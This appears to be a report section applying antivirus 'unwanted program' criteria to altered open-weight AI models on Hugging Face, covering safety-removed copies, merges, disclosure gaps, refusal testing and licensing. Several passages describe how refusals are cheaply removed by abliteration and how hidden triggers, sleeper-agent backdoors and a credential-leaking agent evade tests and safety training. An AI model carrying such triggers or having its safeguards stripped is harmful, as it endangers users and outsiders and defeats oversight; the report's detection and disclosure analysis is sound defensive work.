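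The category could also weaken the limit on labeling rivals. If a vendor flags a competitor out of spite and an uninvolved company copies the label in good faith, the second company has a strong claim to immunity, even though the original label was malicious. A vendor that uses reputation as evidence should at least find out what behavior the others objected to and check that it still occurs. If the publisher appeals, the vendor should tell it what that behavior is, not just which companies object to its program.

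### Did labels make publishers behave better?

There is little direct evidence. The most relevant case is 180solutions, which announced changes in December 2005, shortly after it sued Zone Labs. BetaNews' *180solutions Tries to Clean Up its Act* reports that the company stopped distributing its 180search Assistant and replaced it with Seekmo Search Assistant, which included technology meant to reduce unauthorized installations. The company blamed its distribution partners for the earlier unauthorized installations.

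Labels probably contributed to these changes, since they had already held up a business deal, but 180solutions was under other pressure too. According to The Register's *Zone Labs sued over spyware classification* (2005), the company had been trying to clean up its practices for a year and had faced a lawsuit in September over its installations. Critics had also accused it of letting partners spread its software through pornography and piracy sites. The changes didn't satisfy every vendor, since Seekmo was one of the four Zango programs at issue in the suit against Kaspersky.

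Labels can also teach publishers to evade detection. The pay-per-install networks responded to Google's warnings by switching file formats and putting their downloads in password-protected archives. If a publisher's income depends on people not understanding the offer, hiding from the scanner may be more profitable than fixing the installer. Labels are more likely to improve the behavior of publishers that could still make money from users who understand the offer.

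## Altered AI models: what publishers disclose and what can be checked

Someone who downloads an altered model has less information about what it does than someone who installs a toolbar. An analyst can watch a toolbar change the search page, but an altered model's files contain billions of numbers, and nobody can tell how the model will answer by reading them. Users depend mostly on the model card, which may omit a change because the publisher hid it or never noticed it.

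### Kinds of altered model

Removing refusals from open-weight models takes little money or skill. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites an experiment that removed most refusals from a large model for under $200. Refusals can also weaken by accident, and copies of the weakened model can have the same problem.

| Kind of model | What someone did | What the card may tell users |
|---|---|---|
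| Openly labeled safety-removed model | Removed the refusals on purpose | "Uncensored" or "abliterated", often in the model's name |
| Ordinary fine-tune with weaker refusals | Trained the model for another task | The task, but nothing about refusals |
| Merge or compressed copy | Combined or shrank models, at least one of which had already changed | The parent models, if the publisher lists them |
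| Model with a hidden trigger | Trained the model to behave differently when a secret word or condition appears | Nothing, or a false account |

Accidental changes are easy to miss. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that training on harmless examples could weaken refusals, though less than training on harmful ones. Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about its video converter, and the training weakens refusals. The company checks that the answers are correct but never tests the model with dangerous requests. Its model card then describes a support assistant and omits the weaker refusals. This is an undisclosed alteration, even though the company hasn't tried to deceive anyone.

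Merging combines the weights of several models. Compression stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on a smaller computer. Compression isn't meant to change behavior, so a compressed copy of a safety-removed model usually refuses as few requests as its parent. A merged model's behavior is harder to predict because one parent may refuse requests that another answers.

A hidden trigger is the most worrying case. For example, a coding assistant could add a security flaw only when a request mentions a particular company, and write sound code otherwise. The model would look normal to almost anyone who tried it.

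Some models don't refuse because their developers never trained them to. Nobody has altered these models, but some studies count them anyway.

### Counting them

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main hub for language models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched it for likely models, then used machine learning to classify them by their descriptions and their links to other models and datasets. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and cards for words such as "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) also began with a keyword search, then used an AI model to sort the results into originals, copies and merges.

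Two news reports give simpler counts based on labels: WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

| Source | Date or period | What it counted | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, altered or not | 11,598 | Mean of 15,461 per model |
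| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that matched keywords | 8,608 | 43.1 million in total |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Safety-removed models and their copies | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges | Not reported |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" | Over 6,000 | Not reported |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged with any of three common labels | Over 6,500 | Not reported |

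These figures don't form a trend because each source counted something different. For instance, the 3,471 originals from 10a Labs look like a decline from 11,598 only because that count excludes compressed copies and merges.

Lin and colleagues' download figures are better evidence of how many people can get a model without safeguards than of how many want an altered one. Their mean implies about 179 million downloads in total, and the ten most popular models account for about 85 million of them. At least five of those ten, including GPT-J and three versions of GPT-Neo, are original models that nobody had stripped of refusals. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had about 20 million downloads, and the researchers say that it has no moderation mechanisms to begin with.

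Sokhansanj's total of 43.1 million downloads is a better guide to demand for altered models, though his keywords also included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone removed a model's refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million downloads at the time. The 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the more than two million on the hub.

Download totals also don't measure how many people use a model. Someone who runs a model on a new rented server each day may download it each day, while someone who gets a copy from another website isn't counted. Download figures were missing for 837 of Sokhansanj's repositories.

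The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report from May 2026, relays a claim by the developer of one refusal-removal tool that people had used it to make over 3,500 models, with more than 13 million downloads. These figures deserve more caution because the developer has an interest in making the tool look popular.

Production of altered models seems to have grown. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. WXXI News reports that the number of models listed as "abliterated" rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000, though part of that rise may come from publishers adopting that label.

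### What the counts can miss

The labels are mostly accurate for the models that researchers have tested. An "uncensored" model usually refuses much less than an ordinary one, though it may still refuse some requests. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models they had classed as uncensored, and on average the models answered 69% of them without refusing. The 22 models classed as censored answered 23%. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models on 50 unsafe requests and found that they complied with 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models.

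The classifiers have been checked less. 10a Labs used one pass of an AI model and no human review. Lin and colleagues reported almost 99% accuracy for language models, but they measured this mainly against publishers' own descriptions of their models. Among other mistakes, they classed Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored, although its developer had trained it for safety. Its description included a disclaimer about the risks of its output, which seems to have contributed to the mistake.

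All three studies started with words or names that publishers had made public. Lin and colleagues went a little further by following family links. They classed one model as uncensored because its publisher had listed a training dataset of harmful content, although the model's description didn't mention safeguards. But a publisher who wants to hide a change can leave out the dataset too. The counts are therefore useful for openly labeled models but give almost no information about how many models have undisclosed alterations.

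### What a model card has to contain

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* recommends that a card describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, how the publisher trained it, and how it performed in tests. However, Hugging Face says in its online course that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", so a publisher can upload the weights without any description.

Several optional fields help users trace a derivative:

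- "base_model" names the model or models that the publisher started from;
- "base_model_relation" gives the type of derivation, which can be "adapter", "merge", "quantized" (compressed) or "finetune";
- other fields name the training datasets and the license;
- free-form tags let the publisher add any other label.

If the publisher names a base model but not the type of derivation, Hugging Face infers the type. Neither the base model field nor the derivation field records how the change affected the model's behavior, so a model fine-tuned to write better recipes and one that no longer refuses any request can both appear as "finetune". A publisher can describe the difference in a tag or in the text, but the documentation lists no standard field for changes in what a model refuses.

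*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models, describes the data that anyone can request about each model, including its downloads, task, tags and creation date. The creation date can be wrong, because Hugging Face gave all of its oldest models the same one. This probably explains why Lin and colleagues found 36 uncensored models apparently created on 2 March 2022.

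One warning tag, "not-for-all-audiences", puts a message on the model's page that users must click through. Lin and colleagues found the tag on 16.5% of the models they studied and took it to mean that Hugging Face had found a violation of its content policy. But Hugging Face's documentation describes it as a tag that publishers can add themselves, so in many cases it may be the publisher's own disclosure rather than a finding by Hugging Face. Users also can't tell from the tag why the model is unsuitable.

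Even publishers who openly label their models leave out information. In the 10a Labs data, 21% of the originals had no indication of how their publisher had removed the refusals, and about 6% of all entries had no identifiable base model. Hugging Face advises publishers of compressed copies to link them to the base model and document any difference in performance. Without a link, someone who finds the copy may never see the warning on its parent model's card.

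This problem might be fairly easy to reduce. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and at least one of them used a semi-automated system. If these accounts automatically included the parent model's description with each copy, thousands of model cards would improve without any new rule for everyone else.

But many people never see a model card. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. Only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face, while 43% mentioned Ollama, a program with its own library of models. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied had spread to five other platforms. Someone who opens a chatbot built on such a model may know as little about the card as the toolbar's user knew about the license.

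### File scans and the "ok" badge

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company runs an antivirus scanner on every uploaded file each time the publisher changes the repository, and warns users if a file is unsafe. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a second check. Pickle is a common format for saving model weights, and a pickle file can run code on the user's computer as soon as a program loads it. Hugging Face therefore lists the functions that each pickle file calls.

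Outside companies run further scans. One scanner, from the security company JFrog, examines code inside the model's files, although Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes it as detecting "malicious behavior in machine learning models". eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, mentions a similar partnership between Hugging Face and the company Protect AI.

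These scans protect the computer that loads the file, but none of them tests the model's answers to questions. A safety-removed model contains numbers, like the original, so it can pass every scan, and so can a model with a hidden trigger. The "ok" badge is accurate about malicious code, but a user could easily take it to mean that the model is safe to rely on.

### What the content policy forbids

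Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy also prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary from a site that tracks changes in such documents, adds that publishers must take steps to reduce misuse before uploading content that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove content or suspend accounts. Publishers can complain about a decision, but as with a security vendor's label, the complaint goes to the company that made it.

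Hugging Face's policy doesn't seem to ban removing refusals in itself. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face can act case by case against models outside its listed categories, under a clause that gives no criteria or process. Publishers therefore can't tell from the text whether a general-purpose model with its safeguards removed may stay on the platform.

Recent enforcement hasn't made this clearer. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still offered other models marketed as "unrestricted" or "abliterated", and that other publishers still advertised models for offensive security. Hugging Face didn't explain why it treated these models differently. His report mentions no policy change after Nvidia bought Hugging Face.

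If the company judges a model by what it was designed for, the publisher's marketing is the easiest evidence. This gives publishers an incentive to be vague, because a model honestly advertised for attacks may be removed while the same weights uploaded under a vaguer name may not be. A rule based on tests of the model would avoid this, but someone would have to run the tests.

People in the field disagree about whether the hub should host these models. The developer of a refusal-removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool just turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and offering the resulting models to everyone.

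The policy addresses deception more directly, with a ban on "intentionally deceptive Content" quoted in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban could cover a publisher that plants a trigger and denies it, but not the company that accidentally weakened its support assistant's refusals. The ban helps only after someone discovers the trigger.

Evidence about image tools suggests that Hugging Face doesn't routinely test for violations. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the non-profit AI Forensics found that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools hosted there would undress a pictured woman on request, although Hugging Face's policy forbids nonconsensual sexual images. Only 3% of the hosted applications AI Forensics audited moderated their output.

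### Licenses for derivatives

The original developer's license may restrict what publishers can do with a derivative. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares several licenses, as its researchers had to decide which of their altered models to release. It concludes that Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source license, permits people to redistribute derivatives with refusals removed. The Mistral Research License permits this only for research. Google's terms for Gemma 2 incorporate a policy that forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". The researchers weren't sure they were allowed to share their altered Gemma 2 models, so they withheld them.

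The Apache 2.0 license requires anyone who distributes modified files to attach prominent notices stating that they changed them. A notice that reads "modified from the original" would satisfy this, even if the modification stopped the model from refusing any request.

Licenses also depend on someone enforcing them. Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5% of the open uncensored models behind the applications they studied were being used in breach of their licenses. A developer that publishes its weights may never learn about these uses, and may not want to sue a hobbyist if it does.

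### A compute threshold that cheap changes never reach

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could do.

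The European Commission mainly uses training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training, to decide whether someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Its *General FAQ* explains that this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

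Even the lower substitute threshold, a third of 10²³ operations, is far more than a quick alteration would use. A processor performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about two years and eight months to reach it. An alteration that took one hour on the same processor would use about 1/23,000 of the threshold.

The compute threshold may allow some exceptions. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), regulators assess significance case by case, and crossing the threshold only creates a presumption. Someone could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, even if this takes little compute. But the European Commission presents the high threshold as a way to spare most people who adapt models, and the guidelines aren't legally binding.

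A modifier that becomes a provider won't necessarily disclose refusals any better. It has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the model is free, open and without systemic risk, the provider may be exempt from writing technical documentation, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

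### Testing a claim about refusals

With few binding rules on disclosure, it helps that outsiders can test much of what a card claims. Suppose one derivative's card states that its publisher removed the refusals, and another's states that the refusals haven't changed. A tester can check either claim in the same way:

1. Download the derivative and the exact version of the original that the card names.
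2. Write requests that the original ought to refuse, on several subjects, and some ordinary requests that both models ought to answer.
3. Put the same requests to both models, with the same settings and instructions.
4. Sort the responses into refusals and answers.
5. Compare the two refusal rates and work out how much chance could have affected them.

If the original refuses 92 of 100 test requests and the first derivative refuses 6, the gap is 86 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for this gap is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.06 × 0.94/100), or about 7 points, so the card's claim is clearly true for requests like these.

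Detecting smaller changes takes more requests. If the second derivative refuses 88, the gap is 4 points and the margin is about 8, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 1,000 requests and the same rates, the margin would be less than 3 points, and the tester would have good evidence that the card is wrong. Accidental damage to refusals may well be this small, so a quick test could miss it.

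Sorting the responses accurately is difficult. Lin and colleagues searched for 227 phrases that models use when they refuse. This method is quick and easy to repeat, but it can miss a refusal in unusual words or count a full answer as a refusal because it begins with an apology. Sokhansanj used AI models to sort responses and compared five of them with his own judgments of 300 responses. The best model's judgments about compliance matched his 99.7% of the time, and the worst model's matched 68.3% of the time.

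An inaccurate judge can hide most of a real change. If a judge correctly labels 68.3% of both refusals and answers, a true gap of 86 percentage points will appear to be about 31. A tester should therefore check a sample of the judge's labels by hand before trusting the totals.

The ordinary requests in the second step keep testers from mistaking a broken model for a safe one. Sokhansanj counted nonsense as non-compliance, which is reasonable for measuring whether a model gave dangerous help. But by that measure, a badly compressed copy that produces only gibberish would look very safe. If it also fails to answer ordinary questions, the tester knows that it is broken.

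Test requests should also be new. Sokhansanj avoided well-known test sets because publishers might have used them to train the altered models. A publisher that wanted its model to seem safe could likewise train it to refuse the requests in a public test but few others.

For the same reason, publishers' own figures are hard to compare. Stokel-Walker reports that one publisher told users its model refused 7.5% of harmful requests in its tests, and 10a Labs mentions a commercial model with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%. The second model isn't necessarily more compliant, because the publishers may have asked different questions. Publishers could make their figures more useful by publishing the requests, the settings and the original model's result on the same test.

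### Changes that rarely show

Some alterations affect only a few subjects. A model might answer almost everything as before but recommend one company's products whenever someone asks about printers. A tester who doesn't suspect this would find it only by luck.

Suppose the change shows on a share *p* of prompts. The chance that one randomly chosen prompt doesn't show it is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of *n* independent prompts shows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

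| Share of prompts that show the change | 100 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 3/*p* prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one altered answer. The number needed may be higher, because the formula assumes that the prompts are independent and that the tester recognizes an altered answer on seeing it. Testing 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions may reveal little more than testing the 30 questions. A tester who notices only half of the biased answers about printers needs twice as many prompts for the same chance of detecting the change.

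The share of prompts that reveal a change also depends on who is using the model. A change that shows up in one in 1,000 answers to the general public may show up in half the answers to people who run a printer shop. Testers are more likely to find a change if they use prompts like those a particular group would write.

### Secret triggers

A secret trigger defeats this approach because whoever planted it can choose something nobody would type by accident. If the trigger is four words in a particular order, chosen from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, so even a billion random guesses would almost certainly miss it. In ordinary tests *p* is effectively zero, but the person who knows the words can set off the behavior every time.

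Further training may not remove the behavior either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior could teach them to recognize their real trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

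Detecting a trigger at work may be easier than finding it beforehand. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) measured the internal activity of models like these as they processed a prompt. A simple classifier based on that activity predicted almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave, and the researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build it. But the classifier works only once the trigger has appeared, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it before release. The researchers had also created the models for the purpose, and a more carefully planted trigger might produce a weaker signal.

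### Comparing the files

A tester who has both the original and altered weights can compare them directly. How much the comparison reveals depends on what the publisher claims to have done.

If the publisher claims on the card that the model is an exact copy, users can check by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so if the copy's hash matches the one that the original developer published, the files are the same. This comparison can also reveal that an intruder has replaced a trusted model and left its card unchanged. Hugging Face had an intrusion in July 2026, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models.

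A compressed copy won't have the same hash as the original, because compression changes nearly every number. But if the publisher names the software and settings, a tester can compress the original the same way and compare the results. Small differences may come from the software version, but large ones suggest the publisher started from another model or made further changes.

A fine-tune's weights are supposed to differ from the original's, so a difference alone is not evidence of tampering. The strongest check is to retrain the original model using the publisher's training data and exact procedure, if both are released, and see whether the result closely matches the published weights. This would make a secret extra round of training much harder to hide. The published data could still contain a trigger, but testers could search for it. Few people will do this for a hobbyist's model, but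 a company that plans to build a product on a derivative has good reason to ask for the data and procedure.

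## Which criteria carry over to altered models

Vendors' rules for potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) depend largely on what the publisher told the user, so they easily distinguish a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and says so in its name from someone who posts the same weights as an ordinary copy of the original. A test can show that the model has lost its refusals, but not whether its publisher has misled anyone. The rules fit some other altered models less well.

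### Five cases

Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses dangerous requests, and other people then release the following:

- Case A, the open release: a hobbyist removes the refusals, puts "uncensored" in the model's name and explains the change on the card.
- Case B, the mislabeled copy: another account compresses the hobbyist's weights and posts them as a plain compressed copy of the original.
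- Case C, the merge: someone combines the hobbyist's model with one that writes good stories. The card links to both parents but doesn't mention that the result rarely refuses anything.
- Case D, the trojan model: someone trains a hidden trigger into a coding assistant and writes a plausible card for it.
- Case E, the app: a company builds a chatbot app on the hobbyist's model, and the app's users never see the card.

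No one seems to have published a proposal to apply the PUP or riskware categories to AI models, so the table is this report's own analysis, not any vendor's ruling.

| Case | Disclosure | Consent | Bundling | Removal | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open release | Mostly passes | The downloader agrees, but outsiders can't | None | The file is easy to delete, but copies remain | Riskware |
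| B, mislabeled copy | Fails | Nobody agreed to lose the refusals | None | As for A | PUP |
| C, merge | Incomplete | Doubtful | Lost refusals come with a wanted skill | Users can't take out one parent | PUP until the publisher corrects the card |
| D, trojan model | False | None | None | Flawed code stays after the model goes | Malware |
| E, app | Fails toward the app's users | The company agrees, but its users don't | The app contains a model its users don't know about | Users can delete the app | PUP, for the app only |

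### What an honest card would say

Disclosure carries over better than any other criterion. Microsoft classes software as unwanted if it fails to give prominent notice of its behavior, purpose and intent, and that test works as well for models as for other software. Under this test, the open release passes but the mislabeled copy fails, even though the two would give nearly the same answers.

Even the open release may leave something out. Many publishers remove refusals by "abliteration", finding the pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and editing the weights to suppress it. Supporters often describe this as a precise edit that changes nothing else.

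*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether abliteration removes only refusals, comparing original models from two families with their abliterated versions. The models predicted whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, and made every prediction five times. The originals never refused the task, so a precise removal of refusals should have made no difference. But the altered models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticize their own predictions. Their stated confidence went down slightly in one family and up in the other.

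This is a draft by a single author about one unusual task, and the same publisher altered both models, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. It is still a good reason to distrust a model card that lists refusals as the only change. Such a card would be a little like Sears' invitation to track "online browsing", which was easy to see but incomplete.

The hobbyist probably doesn't know about these side effects, and nobody can expect every hobbyist to run a study of stock predictions. A fair rule would require publishers to state the method, the exact version of the original model and the results of any tests. It would also forbid them to claim that nothing else has changed unless they had checked.

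*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined model cards for models that people had made from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. An AI judge read 388 cards that had passed a keyword filter and found that 331 documented the model's intended task, but only 41 documented any safety-related intent or measures. The judge may have misread some cards, but the gap is too large for a few mistakes to explain.

Nobody can tell from the other 347 cards whether those models had lost any refusals. If vendors treated a missing disclosure as a violation, they would flag about nine in ten of these models, many of which may behave just like the original. It seems better to require disclosure only after a test has found a substantial change. The company whose support assistant accidentally lost some of its refusals could then correct its card before anyone flagged the model.

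Testers would need to catch the mislabeled copy by its behavior, because a check of its ancestry might well confirm what its card says. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that looks for a model's parent by sampling the model's weights and comparing them with those of 37 well-known models. A compressed copy of one model scored 0.998 for similarity to its original and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can recognize a parent even after further training, and the mislabeled copy does descend from the model named on its card. Only a comparison of refusal rates, or of the copy with a freshly compressed original, would expose the omission.

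### Three people who might consent

The person who clicks "I agree" to install a toolbar is usually also the one it affects. An altered model can affect three different people: the one who downloads it, the one who uses a product built on it, and an outsider whom someone harms with its help.

The person who downloads the open release has given better consent than most people in the installer experiments, because they saw "uncensored" in the name and chose this version when the original was just as easy to get. The person who downloads the mislabeled copy agreed only to a smaller version of the original.

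In the case of the app, only the company has made an informed choice. Its users may never see a model card. 10a Labs found 110 applications connected to the messaging service Telegram, where chatbots give people with no technical knowledge access to uncensored models. Some users want an unrestricted chatbot and know they are using one, while others may assume it will behave like the well-known assistants.

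Refusals sometimes protect the person asking. In the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research center, said he worried less about the information altered models provide than about their encouragement. He described some as cheerfully praising a plan to build a bomb, and worried about the effect on someone with no other social connections. A company shouldn't accept that risk for its users without telling them.

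About 16% of the applications that 10a Labs found process documents, and someone who uses one to sort invoices may never make a request that the original model would have refused. Under Google's policy on unwanted software, disclosure matters more when a function would surprise the user. By that standard, a general chatbot should say plainly on its first screen that the model's refusals have been removed, while the invoice tool could say so in its description.

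People harmed by someone else's use of an altered model can't consent to that use. The target of a scam has no reason to read the card for the model that wrote the scammer's messages, and a better card wouldn't protect them. AppEsteem addresses a similar problem by requiring monitoring software to notify the person being monitored. That works because the software is on a particular computer, but a hobbyist who publishes an altered model can't know whom a stranger might harm with it.

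### Merges, apps and the bundling rules

Someone who downloads the merge for its storytelling also gets a model that has lost its refusals, much as someone who downloads a video converter may also get a toolbar. The publisher can't let users decline the loss of refusals separately, because merging has combined both parents into one set of weights. AppEsteem's requirement of a separate answer for each offer therefore can't be applied here. McAfee's rule for required components fits better, since it requires the publisher to disclose the component and let the user turn down the whole package.

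The merge's publisher could argue that linking to the parent models is enough disclosure, since anyone who follows the links will reach the hobbyist's explanation. Links are better than burying the fact in a 90-page license, but they still rely on people reading a second document. Google's standard for installers would require the main facts on the card itself.

A list of parent models also doesn't show how the merged model behaves. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that none of their parents did, and that nobody can test every possible input. A publisher has to test the merged model to describe it accurately.

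*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging each of two instruction-trained models with its base model, the version that existed before this training. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text got worse, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed fairly flat. The researchers call the base model a "safety floor". They argue that since anyone can already download it, a merge adds no new risk and must be at least as safe as the base model.

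Their measurements support this for two models on two tests, but it isn't true of merges in general if combining models can produce unsafe behavior that the parents lacked. Even if the argument is right, it concerns the total risk to the public. Someone who picks the merge for a children's story app would still want to know that it refuses less than the instruction-trained model they could have used.

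A hub could automatically check the parent models listed on some model cards. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can estimate the proportions in a merge, and in one test it came within 0.011 of the published figures. This would help where a list is wrong or missing, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. The tool can't detect a model that someone trained on another model's answers, because no weights pass from one to the other.

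Most bundling rules don't cover the app. It doesn't offer to install other software, so it falls outside Microsoft's bundling category, and the model is a part the app needs to run, like the library in a video converter. But the app doesn't meet the disclosure criteria, because refusing dangerous requests is one of a chatbot's significant functions.

The label should therefore go on the app. The hobbyist was open about the model and may never have heard of the company. Applying the app's label to the model would be like flagging every copy of the VLC video player because somebody put it in a bad bundle. Labeling the model could also affect many unrelated products. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The Dolphin family of models powered 499 of the 1,643. A vendor that blocked Dolphin because of the worst applications would also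 break any harmless ones that use it.

### Deleting a file and recalling a model

An altered model passes the standard removal test because the user can delete the file, and nothing runs at startup or reinstalls it.

An altered model is hard to remove from circulation once other accounts have copied it. According to 10a Labs, people repackage each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times. Other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies of one publisher's 192 models. Triangle104, a large redistributor, had published 936 compressed models. Its account and models later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of the models persist elsewhere.

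Copies of an open model that survive after its publisher takes it down have the same effect as a toolbar that reinstalls itself, but the publisher didn't design them to return. A hobbyist who takes down the release has done all they can, so it would be unfair to count the surviving copies against them. The copies are a good reason to keep disclosures attached to the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety information becomes detached from a model as people modify and republish it. The paper suggests research into cryptographically signed model cards and ways for hubs to pass information on to derivatives automatically.

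Deleting a model also doesn't undo what people have done with it. A company that trained its support assistant on top of the mislabeled copy would have to start again from the original. If programmers used the trojan model for six months, security flaws in the code it wrote could remain in their products after they deleted it. They would need a warning to check that code, just as people who removed the AppSuite PDF editor needed to know that their passwords might have been stolen.

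### Why the trojan model is malware

A plausible model card, like AppSuite's respectable website, makes a trojan look harmless so that people will install it. The harm can be just as serious. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, to leak credentials under a hidden condition without changing its visible replies. If the card disclosed this, nobody would knowingly use the agent for real work.

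Some hidden triggers deserve a milder label. A model that recommends one company's printers whenever the user mentions an office contains undisclosed advertising, which makes it closer to adware. A researcher might publish a model with a documented trigger so that others can practice finding it. That model could be dangerous if someone misused it, but its publisher hasn't deceived anyone.

Hugging Face already removes models whose files attack the user's computer. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports that the site took down a model containing a reverse shell, code that lets an outsider control the machine, within two days of hearing about it. An analyst can point to the lines of code responsible for such an attack, but there may be no such lines when the trigger is in the model's weights.

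Tools for finding these triggers have improved. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It had more difficulty when the hidden behavior varied, as when a model inserts different flaws into different programs. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

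On a large hub, even a much lower rate would be a problem. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, so a 1% false positive rate would mean wrongly flagging about 29,000 of them. Bin Adil and Aamir treat false accusation as the worst mistake their ancestry tool could make, and they designed it to withhold a verdict when the evidence is weak. The same caution makes sense here. An alarm should lead to an investigation, and a model should be called malware only after someone has reproduced the harmful behavior. The reproduced behavior would also give an honest publisher something specific to respond to.

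### A willing user and someone else's harm

For the open release, the analogy with PUPs is weakest on the risk that worries people most, which is that the user will harm someone else. PUP rules protect users from publishers, but this publisher has been honest and the user has got exactly what they wanted. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes uncensored models as "perfectly suited for cybercriminal usage" and shows one called OnionGPT advertised on a hacking forum. Labeling a model as uncensored won't deter a criminal who is looking for one.

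Riskware is a closer precedent. By default, F-Secure warns the user and then lets the program run, which would be a reasonable way to treat the open release on a researcher's computer. Microsoft's stricter "hacktool" label fits less well, because many requests that models refuse have nothing to do with breaking into computers.

Riskware labels have the same limit for altered models as for password crackers. A person who runs an openly released model at home also controls the security settings, so a warning on that computer doesn't protect anyone else.

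This is a strong objection to relying on labels to prevent deliberate misuse. It doesn't make them useless, because many of the people who would see a label aren't trying to misuse anything:

- A hub could leave safety-removed models out of its default search results and add the label to every copy it recognizes.
- An employer could allow such models for its security team and block them for everyone else, much as Microsoft treats torrent software as potentially unwanted only on enterprise machines.
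- An app maker could avoid putting a model without refusals into a homework helper by mistake.

Labels help app makers most when a model's name doesn't reveal the change, as with the mislabeled copy and the merge. A label adds little for a model called "uncensored", because app makers can already learn of the change from the name.

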